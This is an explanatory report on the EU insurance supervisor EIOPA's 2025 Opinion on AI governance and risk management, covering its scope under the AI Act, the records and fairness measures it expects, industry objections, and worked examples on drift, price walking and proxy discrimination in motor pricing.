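# The EIOPA Opinion of 2025 on AI governance and risk management in insurance

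## What the Opinion is and which AI systems it covers

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) is the European Union's agency for insurance and workplace pensions. On 6 August 2025 it published its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, a seventeen-page guidance document for the national authorities that oversee insurers. The Opinion covers the AI systems in insurance that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, neither bans nor treats as high-risk. This group is large and includes motor and home pricing, most claims handling, fraud detection and customer chatbots.

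In each member state, a national supervisor, such as the Central Bank of Ireland, oversees individual insurers day to day. EIOPA does not do this itself, and much of its work is getting these supervisors to act consistently. The Opinion is still about the conduct of firms. It covers insurers and insurance intermediaries, such as brokers, and EIOPA calls them all "undertakings".

EIOPA based the Opinion on three laws and the Commission's detailed rules under them. Solvency II, a directive of 2009, sets requirements for insurers' capital, governance and risk management. The Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD) of 2016 governs how firms design and sell insurance products. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) of 2022 covers IT risk across the financial sector. None of these laws is about machine learning. Article 41 of Solvency II, for instance, requires an effective system of governance,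 and supervisors have to work out what that means for an insurer that sets prices with an algorithm.

A motor insurer might set its premiums with a gradient-boosted tree model (a machine-learning model made up of hundreds of small decision trees) that an outside vendor partly built. The AI Act gives this insurer very few duties, but its supervisor must still judge whether the insurer has the model under control. Before August 2025, the supervisor had little EU-wide guidance on how to apply the general wording of the three laws to such a case.

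### Origins, and how common AI is in insurance

EIOPA had worked on the subject for some years. In 2021 its expert group on digital ethics wrote a report on AI governance principles, and the examples in the Opinion's annex come from that report. In a 2023 supervisory statement on differential pricing, EIOPA named some practices that treat customers unfairly. It consulted the public on a draft of the Opinion from 12 February to 12 May 2025 and published the final text less than three months later.

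By then AI was already common in the industry. According to EIOPA's 2024 report on digitalisation, 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used it. In February 2026 EIOPA (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds of the 347 undertakings it surveyed in 25 countries already used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) puts the share at 65%, with a further 23% planning to adopt it within three years.

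The two sets of figures do not show a trend, because a pricing model and a drafting assistant are different kinds of system and most firms in the newer survey were still at the proof-of-concept stage. About 64% of the uses they reported were internal tools, for example to extract data from invoices or medical reports, and the other 36% were customer-facing. Respondents relied heavily on outside providers, as the motor insurer does. Six months after the Opinion, about 49% had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023.

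### The legal status of an opinion

EIOPA issued the Opinion under Article 29(1)(a) of Regulation 1094/2010, its founding regulation, which gives it the task of building a common supervisory culture. According to EIOPA's table of its instruments, it addresses such opinions to national supervisors when their practices diverge because they interpret the rules differently. It uses supervisory statements, such as the one on pricing, when practices diverge even though the rules are concrete. The choice of an opinion suggests that EIOPA thought the main problem with AI was that supervisors could reasonably disagree about how Solvency II and the IDD applied to it.

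Guidelines under Article 16 of the same regulation carry more weight. EIOPA can address them to insurers as well as supervisors. They are not legally binding either, but according to EIOPA's *Guidelines* page, addressees must "make every effort to comply with them". EIOPA's *Compliance and Reporting Rules* (2015), a standard passage in its guidelines, also give each supervisor two months from the issue of the translated versions to tell EIOPA whether it complies or intends to, with reasons if it does not. Finland's supervisor, FIN-FSA, calls this "comply or explain" in its *Guidelines and recommendations issued by European Supervisory Authorities*.

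The Opinion has no such clause, so a supervisor that disagrees with it does not have to say so. An insurer cannot breach the Opinion itself, only the laws it is based on. EIOPA committed to looking at supervisors' practices two years after publication, in August 2027.

The Opinion still has some force. EIOPA's Board of Supervisors adopted it, and the heads of the national authorities hold the votes on that board, so largely the same people approved the Opinion and will apply it. EIOPA (2025) also presented it as clarifying for the market the "supervisory expectations", meaning what a supervisor should look for when it checks that an undertaking obeys the law. The motor insurer breaks no rule by ignoring the Opinion, but at the next inspection its supervisor may well look for what the Opinion describes. EIOPA maintains that these expectations add nothing to existing law, but others dispute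 this.

### The upper boundary: prohibited and high-risk systems

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and prohibits the practices in the highest tier. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition in workplaces. Most have little to do with insurance, though the ban on workplace emotion recognition would presumably cover a tool that tracks the mood of call-centre staff.

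The Act imposes its fullest set of duties on the providers that develop high-risk AI systems and the deployers that use them. Annex III lists these systems by use. Point 5(c), the one aimed at insurers, covers systems for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. An insurer may also own high-risk systems that are not specific to insurance, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs.

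All other AI systems stay under existing insurance law, with a few light additions. EIOPA listed these in August 2025: certain transparency requirements (such as telling customers that they are dealing with an AI system), the promotion of AI literacy among staff, and voluntary codes of conduct. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026.

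The Opinion covers only AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk under the AI Act. EIOPA acknowledged in paragraph 2.6 that Solvency II and the IDD apply to all AI systems in insurance, but it left out the prohibited and high-risk ones "to avoid regulatory complexities and overlaps". A health insurer using a high-risk system, for example, will have to follow the Act's own governance and risk management rules, and a second text on the same subjects in slightly different words could leave it unsure which to satisfy.

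A delay to the AI Act has since weakened that reasoning. When EIOPA wrote the Opinion, the duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Health pricing models therefore have sixteen more months outside the Opinion and without the duties that were the reason for excluding them. Solvency II and the IDD still bind health insurers, and supervisors can choose to apply EIOPA's reasoning to them. But motor insurers currently have more AI-specific guidance than health insurers, whose models the EU's legislators considered more dangerous.

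The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published on 19 May, are the best guide to exactly which insurance systems are high-risk. They state that point 5(c) does not cover motor or home insurance. A system that predicts a risk group's yearly medical cost as the basis for its premium is high-risk, as is one that assesses applicants for life insurance. Claims management falls outside the class even in health insurance, because checking whether a claim is valid differs from assessing or pricing a person's risk. A separate fraud detection system is also outside the class, but a pricing system remains high-risk if a fraud feature is added to it.

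Elsewhere the Commission reads the category broadly. It would count accident and sickness cover and private long-term care policies as health insurance, and would also include credit life insurance and some personal pension products. PensionsEurope (2026), a pension industry association, objected to the inclusion of pensions, which point 5(c) does not mention. Each of these choices changes which systems the Opinion covers. Under the draft, a motor insurer that also used AI to price personal accident cover for drivers would have a high-risk system in addition to its ordinary one.

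The draft guidelines are not law. Their general part, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

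Two provisions of the Act can also change which systems the Opinion covers. Under Article 6(3), a system in an area listed in Annex III can leave the high-risk class if it does only minor work, such as a preparatory task. A life insurer's system would then come under the Opinion. Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to Annex III, so motor pricing could become high-risk later.

### The lower boundary: what counts as an AI system

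The Opinion applies only to AI systems as defined in Article 3(1) of the AI Act. Under that definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Insurers have long set prices with statistical models that were not originally called AI, and the Opinion can cover these models only if they infer in this sense.

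The traditional pricing tool is the generalised linear model (GLM). In motor insurance an actuary might model how often a customer will claim as

expected claims per year = exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where each x is a rating factor, such as the driver's age band or the type of car, and a computer estimates the b's from past claims. Because of the exponential, each factor multiplies the result. If the coefficient for drivers under 25 comes out at 0.47, their expected number of claims is about 1.6 times that of the reference group, other things equal, and anyone can read this off the model. The actuary decides which factors go in and in what form. A similar model for the average cost of a claim then turns the frequency into a premium, before expenses and profit.

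A gradient-boosted tree model starts from a crude prediction, say the average for all customers. The algorithm fits a small decision tree to the errors that remain, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction, and repeats this many times:

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν·hₘ(x)

Here Fₘ is the prediction after m rounds, hₘ is the tree from round m, and ν is a small number, perhaps 0.05, that limits the size of each step. The procedure picks out groups such as young drivers of powerful cars in cities from the data, so an actuary doesn't have to specify them in advance. The resulting price is a sum over hundreds of trees, so there is no single coefficient for age to look up.

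In footnote 11 of the Opinion, EIOPA quotes the Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system, which a specialist blog post, Burning Cost's *EU AI Act insurance pricing* (2026), dates to 6 February 2025. The quoted passage excludes systems that improve, speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission accepts that such models can infer but considers that they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It treats many years of established use as one sign of this.

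The exemption could easily extend to GLMs in general, because linear and logistic regression are GLMs. A claim-frequency model differs from them mainly in the probability distribution it assumes and the function that connects the factors to the prediction. Insurers have also used GLMs for decades. Boosted trees have a weaker claim to the exemption, because the passage does not mention them and the algorithm learns the shape of the relationship as well as the size of each effect. So GLMs are probably outside the definition and boosted trees probably inside, though neither conclusion is secure. Read literally, the Commission's sentence is about systems that assist with optimisation, which does not fit a regression that sets a price. And "many years" is a vague test that gradient boosting, which is about 25 years old, might also meet.

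In *EIOPA Consultation*, its reply to the 2025 consultation, the Actuarial Association of Europe asked EIOPA to confirm that traditional GLMs fall outside the definition. It also asked what EIOPA expects where a GLM forms part of a more complex or partly automated system. An insurer can easily build such a mixture by using boosted trees to find useful combinations of factors and adding the best ones to a GLM. The result is still a linear model, but its design owes much to machine learning. The final Opinion contains the footnote but no statement about GLMs, pure or mixed. EIOPA wrote that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, might clarify the definition later.

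By July 2026 the association was asking the Commission to confirm that GLMs, mortality tables and two other established kinds of model are not AI systems, according to Hadjistyllis (2026) in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission's draft gave actuaries some reason to worry, because one of its high-risk examples is a life insurance system that relies on mortality tables, and another is the prediction of medical costs for a risk group, which a GLM can do.

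Whether a GLM counts as an AI system matters more in health insurance than in motor. If a health insurer's GLM is not an AI system, it falls outside the high-risk class. A motor insurer would gain much less by going back to a GLM. EIOPA points out in the last sentence of paragraph 2.10 that insurance law requires adequate and proportionate governance and risk management for mathematical models, whether or not they count as AI. A supervisor can ask about the data, records and controls behind a linear model under the same articles of Solvency II as for an AI system.

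Four systems show how the boundaries work together.

| System | AI system under the Act? | Class under the Act | Within the Opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health premiums set by machine learning | Yes | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 | No, though Solvency II and the IDD apply |
| Motor premiums set by boosted trees | Probably | Neither prohibited nor high-risk | Yes, if it is an AI system |
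| Motor premiums set by a GLM | Probably not | None, if it is not an AI system | Probably not, though insurance law still requires controls |
| Claims chatbot built on a language model | Yes | Not high-risk, but customers must know it is AI | Yes |

The chatbot stays outside the AI Act's high-risk class only while it is limited to claims. If a health insurer also used it to question new applicants and produce risk scores for them, it would be high-risk, because on the European Commission's reading a system can qualify even if a listed purpose is only one of its uses. The motor model cannot become high-risk in this way while it prices only motor cover. EIOPA also refers to "higher risk uses" within the Opinion's own scope, and these may well include motor pricing, but the term is unrelated to the AI Act's high-risk category.

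## Risk management, and whether the Opinion adds new obligations

EIOPA wrote in paragraph 2.8 of the Opinion that it "does not set out new requirements", and in paragraph 2.9 that the Opinion interprets provisions which legislators adopted when AI systems did not exist or were not widely used. On this view, a supervisor that asks the motor insurer for records of its pricing model is only enforcing Solvency II and the IDD.

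EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), a cost-benefit paper published with the Opinion, explains why EIOPA saw a need for guidance. Without guidance, EIOPA argued, national supervisors might take different approaches, and insurers might delay investing in AI because they did not know what supervisors wanted. Insurers that did invest might have to rebuild their controls if guidance came later. EIOPA expected the Opinion to cost little because insurers have to obey the law anyway. It did not quantify any of these effects, and its argument is partly circular, because the cost is low only if the law already requires what the Opinion describes, which insurers dispute.

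EIOPA also considered writing detailed guidance for specific uses of AI. It conceded that general guidance might be too vague for some of them. But detailed guidance would have cost insurers more to follow, and EIOPA could only have produced it gradually, leaving customers unprotected in the meantime. It chose general guidance "at this stage" and kept open the option of writing detailed guidance later.

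### Assessing the risk of each system

An undertaking first assesses the risk of each AI system it uses. The more harm a system could do, the fuller the assessment EIOPA expects. Under paragraph 3.3, the undertaking considers how much data the system processes, how sensitive the data are, how many customers it affects and whether some are vulnerable. It also considers how far the system acts on its own, whether customers deal with it directly, and what harm it could do to a person, for example through discrimination. Some factors are specific to insurance, such as whether underwriting the risk requires personal data like age, and whether the cover is compulsory or important for financial inclusion. Paragraph 3.4 adds risks to the undertaking's own business continuity, finances, legal obligations and reputation.

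The motor-pricing model ranks high on most of these criteria. Third-party motor cover is compulsory in the EU, the model affects every customer, and it probably uses age. An error would also hurt the insurer, because a model that underestimates claims by 5% leaves the whole portfolio underpriced.

A tool that summarises minutes and supplier contracts for staff would rank as low risk, and a page of assessment might be enough. Using the same tool on claim files would need a fuller assessment. The files may contain medical reports, and a summary that leaves out an injury could lead a claims handler to pay too little. In EIOPA's survey of February 2026, insurers cited inaccurate output more than any other risk of generative AI. Because the risk depends on how staff use the tool, the insurer has to assess each use separately.

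EIOPA gave no weights or thresholds for combining the criteria, so two insurers could reasonably rate the same fraud-detection system differently. Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, objected to the discrimination criterion in its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025). It argued that any system that affects customers might discriminate, so all such systems could end up in the top group. EIOPA kept the criterion but added the distinction between customer-facing and internal uses, which the federation had asked for and which the February draft, EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (2025), lacked.

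The test is also broader than the law it is based on. Article 41 of Solvency II requires governance in proportion to the nature, scale and complexity of the insurer's operations, and Article 25 of the IDD ties product approval to the nature of the product. Neither refers to the effect of a single computer system on customers. AAE (2025), the actuaries' association, welcomed combining the two criteria as "complementary". But if a small insurer with a simple business uses AI to price compulsory cover, Article 41 alone would suggest light controls, while the Opinion points to strong ones.

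### Choosing measures in six areas

In the second step, the undertaking chooses measures that fit the assessed risk. Paragraph 3.7 lists six areas, and EIOPA allows a strong measure in one to make up for a weakness in another. For instance, nobody can fully explain how a language model arrived at a summary, but an employee can check the summary against the original. For the motor model, a supervisor would expect substantial measures in all six areas.

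The table lists what EIOPA expects alongside the articles it cites. Regulation 2015/35 contains the detailed rules under Solvency II, and Regulation 2017/2358 contains the detailed rules on product design under the IDD.

| Area | Legal basis | What EIOPA adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and ethics | IDD Art. 17: act honestly, fairly and in customers' best interests | Regular monitoring of a system's outcomes, including with fairness metrics |
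| Data governance | Solvency II Art. 82, Reg. 2015/35 Art. 260, Reg. 2017/2358 Art. 6: good data for reserves and underwriting, product testing | The same data standards for every AI system |
| Documentation and record keeping | Reg. 2015/35 Art. 258(1)(i), Reg. 2017/2358 Art. 9: orderly business records, records of product approval | Records that make a model reproducible |
| Transparency and explainability | IDD Art. 20, Reg. 2015/35 Art. 258, Reg. 2017/2358 Art. 8: clear product information, reliable information systems, suitable sales channels | Meaningful explanations of a system's outcomes |
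| Human oversight | Solvency II Art. 46, Reg. 2015/35 Art. 258(2), Reg. 2017/2358 Art. 7: internal control, policies, product monitoring | Defined roles throughout a system's life |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Solvency II Art. 46, Reg. 2015/35 Art. 258, DORA Arts. 6–12: internal control, information security, continuity plans | Defined accuracy levels and performance metrics |

Data governance is the clearest case of EIOPA applying a rule beyond its scope. Article 82 requires complete, accurate and appropriate data for calculating technical provisions, the reserves an insurer holds against future claims. Article 260 covers underwriting data, so it plausibly applies to the motor model. Neither article covers a claims chatbot, but EIOPA expects the same data quality for it.

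The Opinion has even less legal basis for brokers. The Solvency II articles bind only insurers. That leaves the IDD and DORA, and DORA exempts small and medium-sized intermediaries.

### The AI policy and the records

Under paragraph 3.9, an undertaking needs to define and document its approach to AI across the organisation and review it regularly, especially when the number or importance of its AI systems changes. In the draft, EIOPA wanted this in a "relevant policy document", such as an IT or AI strategy. The final text lets undertakings build on existing frameworks, including those for enterprise risk, model risk and product oversight. Article 258(2) of Regulation 2015/35 already requires insurers to have policies on internal control, internal audit and outsourcing. These policies don't have to mention AI, but an insurer with a good model-risk policy could probably meet the expectation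 in paragraph 3.9 by adding a few pages. The half of insurers without a dedicated AI policy in early 2026 were therefore not necessarily falling short.

Record keeping asks for more work. Under paragraph 3.23, undertakings should keep appropriate records of training data, testing data and modelling methods, so that someone else can trace and reproduce what they did. Annex I gives an example for higher-risk uses, with eleven types of record. For the motor model they might look like this:

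| Record | What the motor insurer might write down |
|---|---|
| Reasons for using AI | Why it wanted a machine-learning model and how this fits its strategy |
| Integration into IT infrastructure | How the quotation system uses the model, and any major changes |
| Staff involved | Who designed and installed the model, and what training they need |
| Data collection | How it selected past policies and claims and looked for bias |
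| Data preparation | The rating factors, their ranges, and the split between training and test data |
| Data post-processing | How and when it improves the data |
| Technical choices | Why it chose boosted trees, which software libraries it used, and the model's limits |
| Code and data | The code and, for high-impact uses, the training data, settings and random seeds |
| Model performance | The performance measures, the level it considers good enough, and the review dates |
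| Model security | Protection against attacks and manipulated data |
| Ethics and trustworthiness assessment | The impact assessment and how the controls deal with the risks it found |

A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. Boosted-tree software often fits each tree to a random sample of the data, so a different seed produces slightly different trees and slightly different premiums for some customers. An auditor who has the same code, data, settings and seed can rebuild the model behind a price that a customer paid two years ago. If keeping all of these is too burdensome, the annex allows other measures that keep the model auditable.

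Article 258 requires "adequate and orderly records", which is much less specific than asking a firm to record random seeds. Article 9 of Regulation 2017/2358 comes closer, because it requires firms to document product approval and show the documents to supervisors on request, but neither article mentions reproducing a model. EIOPA seems to have recognised this. It changed "should be kept" in the draft to "could be kept" in the final version when describing records for higher-risk uses, and added that the annex is not "prescriptive guidance". Paragraph 3.23 still uses "should" for the general expectation, however. The motor insurer could leave out the seeds, but it would need another way to show a supervisor how it arrived at its model.

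### Systems from outside vendors

The draft mentioned outside suppliers only in passing, while the final text has a full paragraph on them. Under paragraph 3.11, undertakings are "ultimately responsible" for the AI systems they use, whoever developed them. They should obtain information and assurances from the supplier about the system's capabilities, its limits and the data behind it. Where the supplier's intellectual property rights prevent this, EIOPA expects undertakings to make up for the missing information, for example through contract clauses, external audits or their own testing.

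Suppose a vendor supplies the motor insurer with a risk score for each type of car and refuses to disclose the training data. The insurer can still run the score on its own past policies, compare the predicted claims with the actual ones, and repeat the test after every update. It can also insist on a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of updates and allow audits.

Insurance Europe had asked for more relief, arguing that the expectation on training records should not apply to bought-in systems at all, because insurers often cannot get the datasets or the code. It wrote that reasonable steps to obtain information should be enough, since the law obliges providers to share documentation. The point about the law is weak for motor insurance, because the AI Act puts such duties mainly on providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A vendor of motor-pricing software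 may therefore owe the insurer only what the contract provides. EIOPA accepted that access can be difficult, but it still expects the insurer to deal with the risk.

Paragraph 3.11 cites no article of its own. In *BETTER FINANCE responds to EIOPA's Public Consultation on the Opinion on AI*, Commain derived the insurer's liability from Article 49 of Solvency II, which keeps an insurer responsible for what it outsources, and argued that it is irrelevant to customers who developed a system. BETTER FINANCE is a European federation of investors and users of financial services. EIOPA could have given the paragraph a firmer basis by citing Article 49 and Articles 28 to 30 of DORA, which cover contracts with technology suppliers, although buying finished software may not count as outsourcing under Article 49.

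### Accuracy, robustness and security

EIOPA expects undertakings to define how accurate, robust and secure each system has to be, and then to measure whether it stays that way. The right measure depends on the system. For fraud detection, one option is recall, the share of fraudulent claims that the system catches: if it flags 80 out of 100, recall is 80%. A pricing model predicts amounts, so the motor insurer might instead track

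actual-to-expected ratio = actual claim costs / predicted claim costs

A ratio of 1.10 means that claims cost 10% more than the model predicted. If the ratio was close to 1 at launch and then climbs, the model may be drifting, which means that current conditions no longer match its training data, for instance because repair costs have risen.

The sentence about drift and a paragraph on testing a system's connections to other AI systems are new in the final text, so the consultation added to the Opinion as well as softening it. Insurance Europe had pointed out that the usual accuracy measures do not work for generative AI, because its answers to the same question can vary. It asked EIOPA to expect metrics only "where appropriate". EIOPA added those words, but only for fairness metrics.

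On security, paragraph 3.38 names data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false records in the training data, and adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to mislead a system. For example, a claimant could submit a doctored photograph of a damaged car. EIOPA also expects a fall-back plan, which the motor insurer could provide by keeping its old GLM tariff ready for use.

DORA supports most of this directly, since Articles 6 to 12 require financial firms to manage technology risk and test their continuity plans. The expectation on accuracy has a weaker basis, because Article 46 of Solvency II requires effective internal control but does not specifically address how well a model predicts. The closest match is Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems and is headed "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". Insurance Europe asked whether EIOPA meant to apply the Act's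 high-risk rules to every AI system in insurance. EIOPA said in paragraph 2.8 that it did not, and under the Opinion insurers set their own accuracy levels. But the Act clearly influenced the list of areas.

### The dispute over new obligations

Insurance Europe argued that the draft Opinion created new obligations despite saying that it did not. It was concerned that supervisors and insurers might treat EIOPA's expectations as duties because the draft used "should" so often. The federation wanted EIOPA to delete anything that existing law did not explicitly cover, or at least label it as a suggestion, and to state which law each item came from.

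EIOPA made only limited changes. The second step now says that undertakings "should" develop measures that "aim to ensure" responsible use, instead of saying that they "shall" develop measures that "ensure" it. Nearly all the other "shoulds" remain. Each area still lists articles and then expectations, and the reader has to work out which expectation belongs to which article.

Insurance Europe wrote that insurers already have demanding risk management, and also that the Opinion would require significant money and effort from them. Both can be true only if the Opinion goes well beyond what insurers do today, and Insurance Europe gave no figures to show that it does.

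Commain agreed with the insurers that EIOPA should not add to the legislation, but disagreed with them about what it already requires. He argued that an insurer's duty to keep records of its operations also covers any AI it uses in them, which is "merely the logical extension of existing legislation to new processes". He also wanted insurers to carry out a proper assessment before they label any system "low risk", because a seemingly trivial internal tool can disrupt services to customers. Insurers would have to document the assessment, because a supervisor could not otherwise check the label.

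Under the final Opinion, undertakings should assess every system, but only the annex, which covers higher-risk uses, mentions a record of the assessment. An insurer that wrongly rates its AI system for summarising claims as harmless might therefore have no record of why it did so. EIOPA did not adopt Commain's proposal to add energy use to the six areas.

Others were also divided. The Actuarial Association of Europe thought that the draft avoided "unnecessary additional requirements". EIOPA's Insurance and Reinsurance Stakeholder Group reported "intense debate" among its members in its advice (IRSG, 2025, document IRSG-25/08).

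Commain's argument is convincing up to a point. A model that sets premiums is part of the business, so records about it are business records. But the law leaves open how detailed they must be, and EIOPA chose one of several possible readings. The motor insurer could argue, perhaps correctly, that Article 258 requires less than full reproducibility, but it would have to make that argument to a supervisor that can refer to the Opinion. ICISA's *Understanding the Implications of Europe's Latest AI Regulatory Guidance*, from the trade body for credit insurers, accepts that the Opinion creates no new requirements but still advises insurers to read it carefully.

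Insurance Europe's last worry was that two authorities might supervise one firm. Under the AI Act, financial supervisors are meant to enforce it in their sector, but according to the federation some countries planned to give the job to another body, such as the data protection authority. An insurer that sells both health and motor cover could then answer to one authority for its health pricing model and to another for its motor model. The Opinion does not address this, but EIOPA raised questions about supervisory responsibilities in a letter to the EU institutions on 13 April 2026, according to A&L Goodbody's *Financial Services Regulation and Compliance* (2026). Fiedler (2026) reported from Germany that supervision under the Act initially concerns transparency and prohibited practices. The problem will grow when the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

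### Supervision since August 2025

There is little public evidence of national supervisors using the Opinion. Germany's BaFin has issued non-binding guidance on AI as a technology risk, but according to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*, the guidance interprets DORA and related EU rules. BaFin expects firms to bring AI systems fully into existing governance, testing and vendor controls. These expectations overlap with the Opinion's and lend some support to EIOPA's claim that its expectations follow from existing law, at least for security and vendors. Fiedler (2026), in *BaFin*, reported that Julia Wiens, BaFin's head of insurance supervision, also prefers to use the flexibility in the current legal framework before calling for new rules.

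EIOPA has since found places where existing law fits AI badly. *EIOPA's Third IDD Report* (Lehtmets, 2026) describes the findings on the IDD, which applies the same rules whatever technology a firm uses. Article 10 requires distributors and their employees to have adequate knowledge, skills and good repute. A chatbot that gives advice can have none of these in the legal sense, so it is unclear who is accountable for the advice. Supervisors also struggle to investigate chatbots, because the answers vary between models and over time, and sometimes a screenshot is the only evidence. The findings concern sales and advice more than risk management, but they limit how far EIOPA can rely on reinterpreting existing rules. They also strengthen the practical case for keeping records.

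In the Opinion, EIOPA planned more detailed analysis of specific AI systems and further guidance "as appropriate". The guidance it issued in July 2026, *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (EIOPA, 2026), addressed a different danger. In it, the three EU financial authorities warned that the most advanced AI models can quickly find and exploit software vulnerabilities, including in infrastructure that many firms share. They called for a consistent, risk-based supervisory approach, according to ESMA (2026), the securities authority among the three. The threat comes mainly from attackers using AI, but it makes the security part of the Opinion more urgent for the motor insurer.

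The review due in August 2027 will examine whether national supervisors' practices have converged. Even if it finds that they all ask motor insurers for the same records, it could leave unresolved whether the law requires insurers to keep them.

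## Fairness, biased data and pricing by risk

Fairness is the first of EIOPA's six areas and has the vaguest legal basis. Article 17 of the IDD sets a duty to act honestly, fairly and in customers' best interests, but it does not define fairness. Insurers routinely charge some customers more than others, and few people object when a 19-year-old with a fast car pays more than a 50-year-old with a slow one. Supervisors need some way to tell acceptable price differences from unfair ones.

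EIOPA's *Supervisory statement on differential pricing practices in non-life insurance lines of business* (2023) covers cases where customers with similar risks and service costs pay different premiums for the same product. EIOPA singled out "price walking", in which an insurer repeatedly raises a customer's premium at renewal for reasons unrelated to risk or cost, for example because the customer rarely shops around. EIOPA considers this a breach of Article 17 because it penalises loyal customers and is especially likely to harm older, poorer and less educated people.

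Suppose the motor insurer has a second model that predicts how large an increase each driver will accept before leaving. If it uses those predictions to raise premiums year after year, it is price walking, however accurate its claims model may be. To detect this, EIOPA suggested tracking

premium ratio = actual premium / technical premium

where the technical premium reflects only the customer's risk and the cost of service. If long-standing customers have a ratio of 1.3 and new customers with the same risk have 0.95, loyal drivers are overpaying. The statement applies with or without AI. It does not rule out every price difference unrelated to risk, so a clearly advertised first-year discount seems to remain possible.

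### Biased data

Besides loyalty pricing, the Opinion covers the data used to train and test models. Under Solvency II, data must be complete, accurate and appropriate. For training and test data, EIOPA takes this to mean that the data include enough history, contain no material errors and suit their intended purpose. The same standard applies to data that an undertaking buys from a third party.

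Data can meet all three criteria and still be biased. If an insurer's investigators used to check claims from certain districts more closely, they will have found more fraud there. A model trained on their files will flag the same districts, even though every record is correct.

In the February draft, EIOPA wanted training data to be "free of bias". Insurance Europe called this unrealistic, because some biases become apparent only once a model is running, and asked EIOPA to delete the phrase or at least write "unwanted bias". The Actuarial Association of Europe proposed that insurers instead show they had taken reasonable steps, with tests before and after modelling.

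Commain, writing for BETTER FINANCE, also accepted that perfect data are hard to get. He would let firms use flawed data for minor internal tools if they could prove they understood the effects, and would be strictest about pricing, underwriting and claims. But he wanted firms to abandon a project if the data were too poor.

In the final Opinion, EIOPA asks for "reasonable efforts to remove biases in the data". It had already written of "reasonable efforts" in 2023, so it mostly returned to its earlier wording. EIOPA also dropped the draft's explanation that complete data are representative of the population. Undertakings should document and address the limits of their data, but EIOPA did not say when those limits should stop a project.

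Insurance Europe was right that nobody can certify a dataset as free of bias, but Commain's limit would still have been useful. Without it, a motor insurer entering a new country with two years of claims from a single city could document this weakness, add a few corrections and launch the model anyway.

### Proxy discrimination

In the final text, EIOPA also expects insurers to look for variables that discriminate by proxy. Footnote 13, which the draft lacked, describes proxy discrimination as inferring a characteristic that insurers may not use, such as ethnicity, from one that seems legitimate, such as location. Insurers should remove a proxy unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and its use is appropriate and necessary.

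This test comes from the European Commission's 2012 guidelines on the Test-Achats judgment. In that 2011 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had allowed insurers to charge men and women different premiums. The Commission explained how insurers could treat factors that correlate with sex, using two examples from motor insurance that EIOPA repeats. Insurers may still charge more for a larger engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. They may not vary the price with the driver's height or weight, presumably because an engine affects the risk of an accident while weight is mainly a proxy for the driver's sex.

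Some arithmetic shows how a model can discriminate by sex without ever seeing it. Suppose men cost a motor insurer 600 euros a year and women 400, whatever they weigh, and half the drivers are men. Men make up 80% of the heavier half and 20% of the lighter half. A model that knows only weight will predict:

- heavier drivers: 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = 560 euros
- lighter drivers: 0.2 × 600 + 0.8 × 400 = 440 euros

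Weight has no effect on claims here, and the model uses it only as a proxy for the driver's sex. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) reports the same effect in simulated data, where smoking habits differ between men and women and premiums still discriminate after gender is removed from the model's inputs.

One remedy is discrimination-free pricing, which Huang and Hooker (2026) credit to Lindholm and colleagues in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. The insurer first estimates the cost for men and women separately, then averages the two estimates using the same weights for every customer. Here the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, so heavier and lighter drivers both pay 500 euros. If a large engine added 100 euros to the cost of men and women alike, customers with large engines would still pay 100 euros more. The method therefore gives roughly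 the results that the Commission wanted in its two examples.

It works only if the insurer knows the protected characteristic for at least some customers. Motor insurers often know a driver's sex, and EU law lets them record it for monitoring. They rarely know ethnicity, which is sensitive data under EU data protection law. The Actuarial Association of Europe asked for guidance on how to test for bias in such cases, but EIOPA gave none. Auditors in the United States often infer race from surnames and addresses, but *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that errors in these guesses can distort the result.

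There is also a legal gap, because Test-Achats and the Commission's guidelines concern sex, while EIOPA's example of a proxy is location standing in for ethnicity. Extending the reasoning to ethnicity is probably sound, since the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 has a very similar test for indirect discrimination. But EIOPA does not cite that directive or give an example of how the test would apply to a postcode. Postcodes help predict claims because traffic and theft vary from place to place. A supervisor could reply that the motor insurer should measure traffic and theft directly, in which case the postcode might not be necessary.

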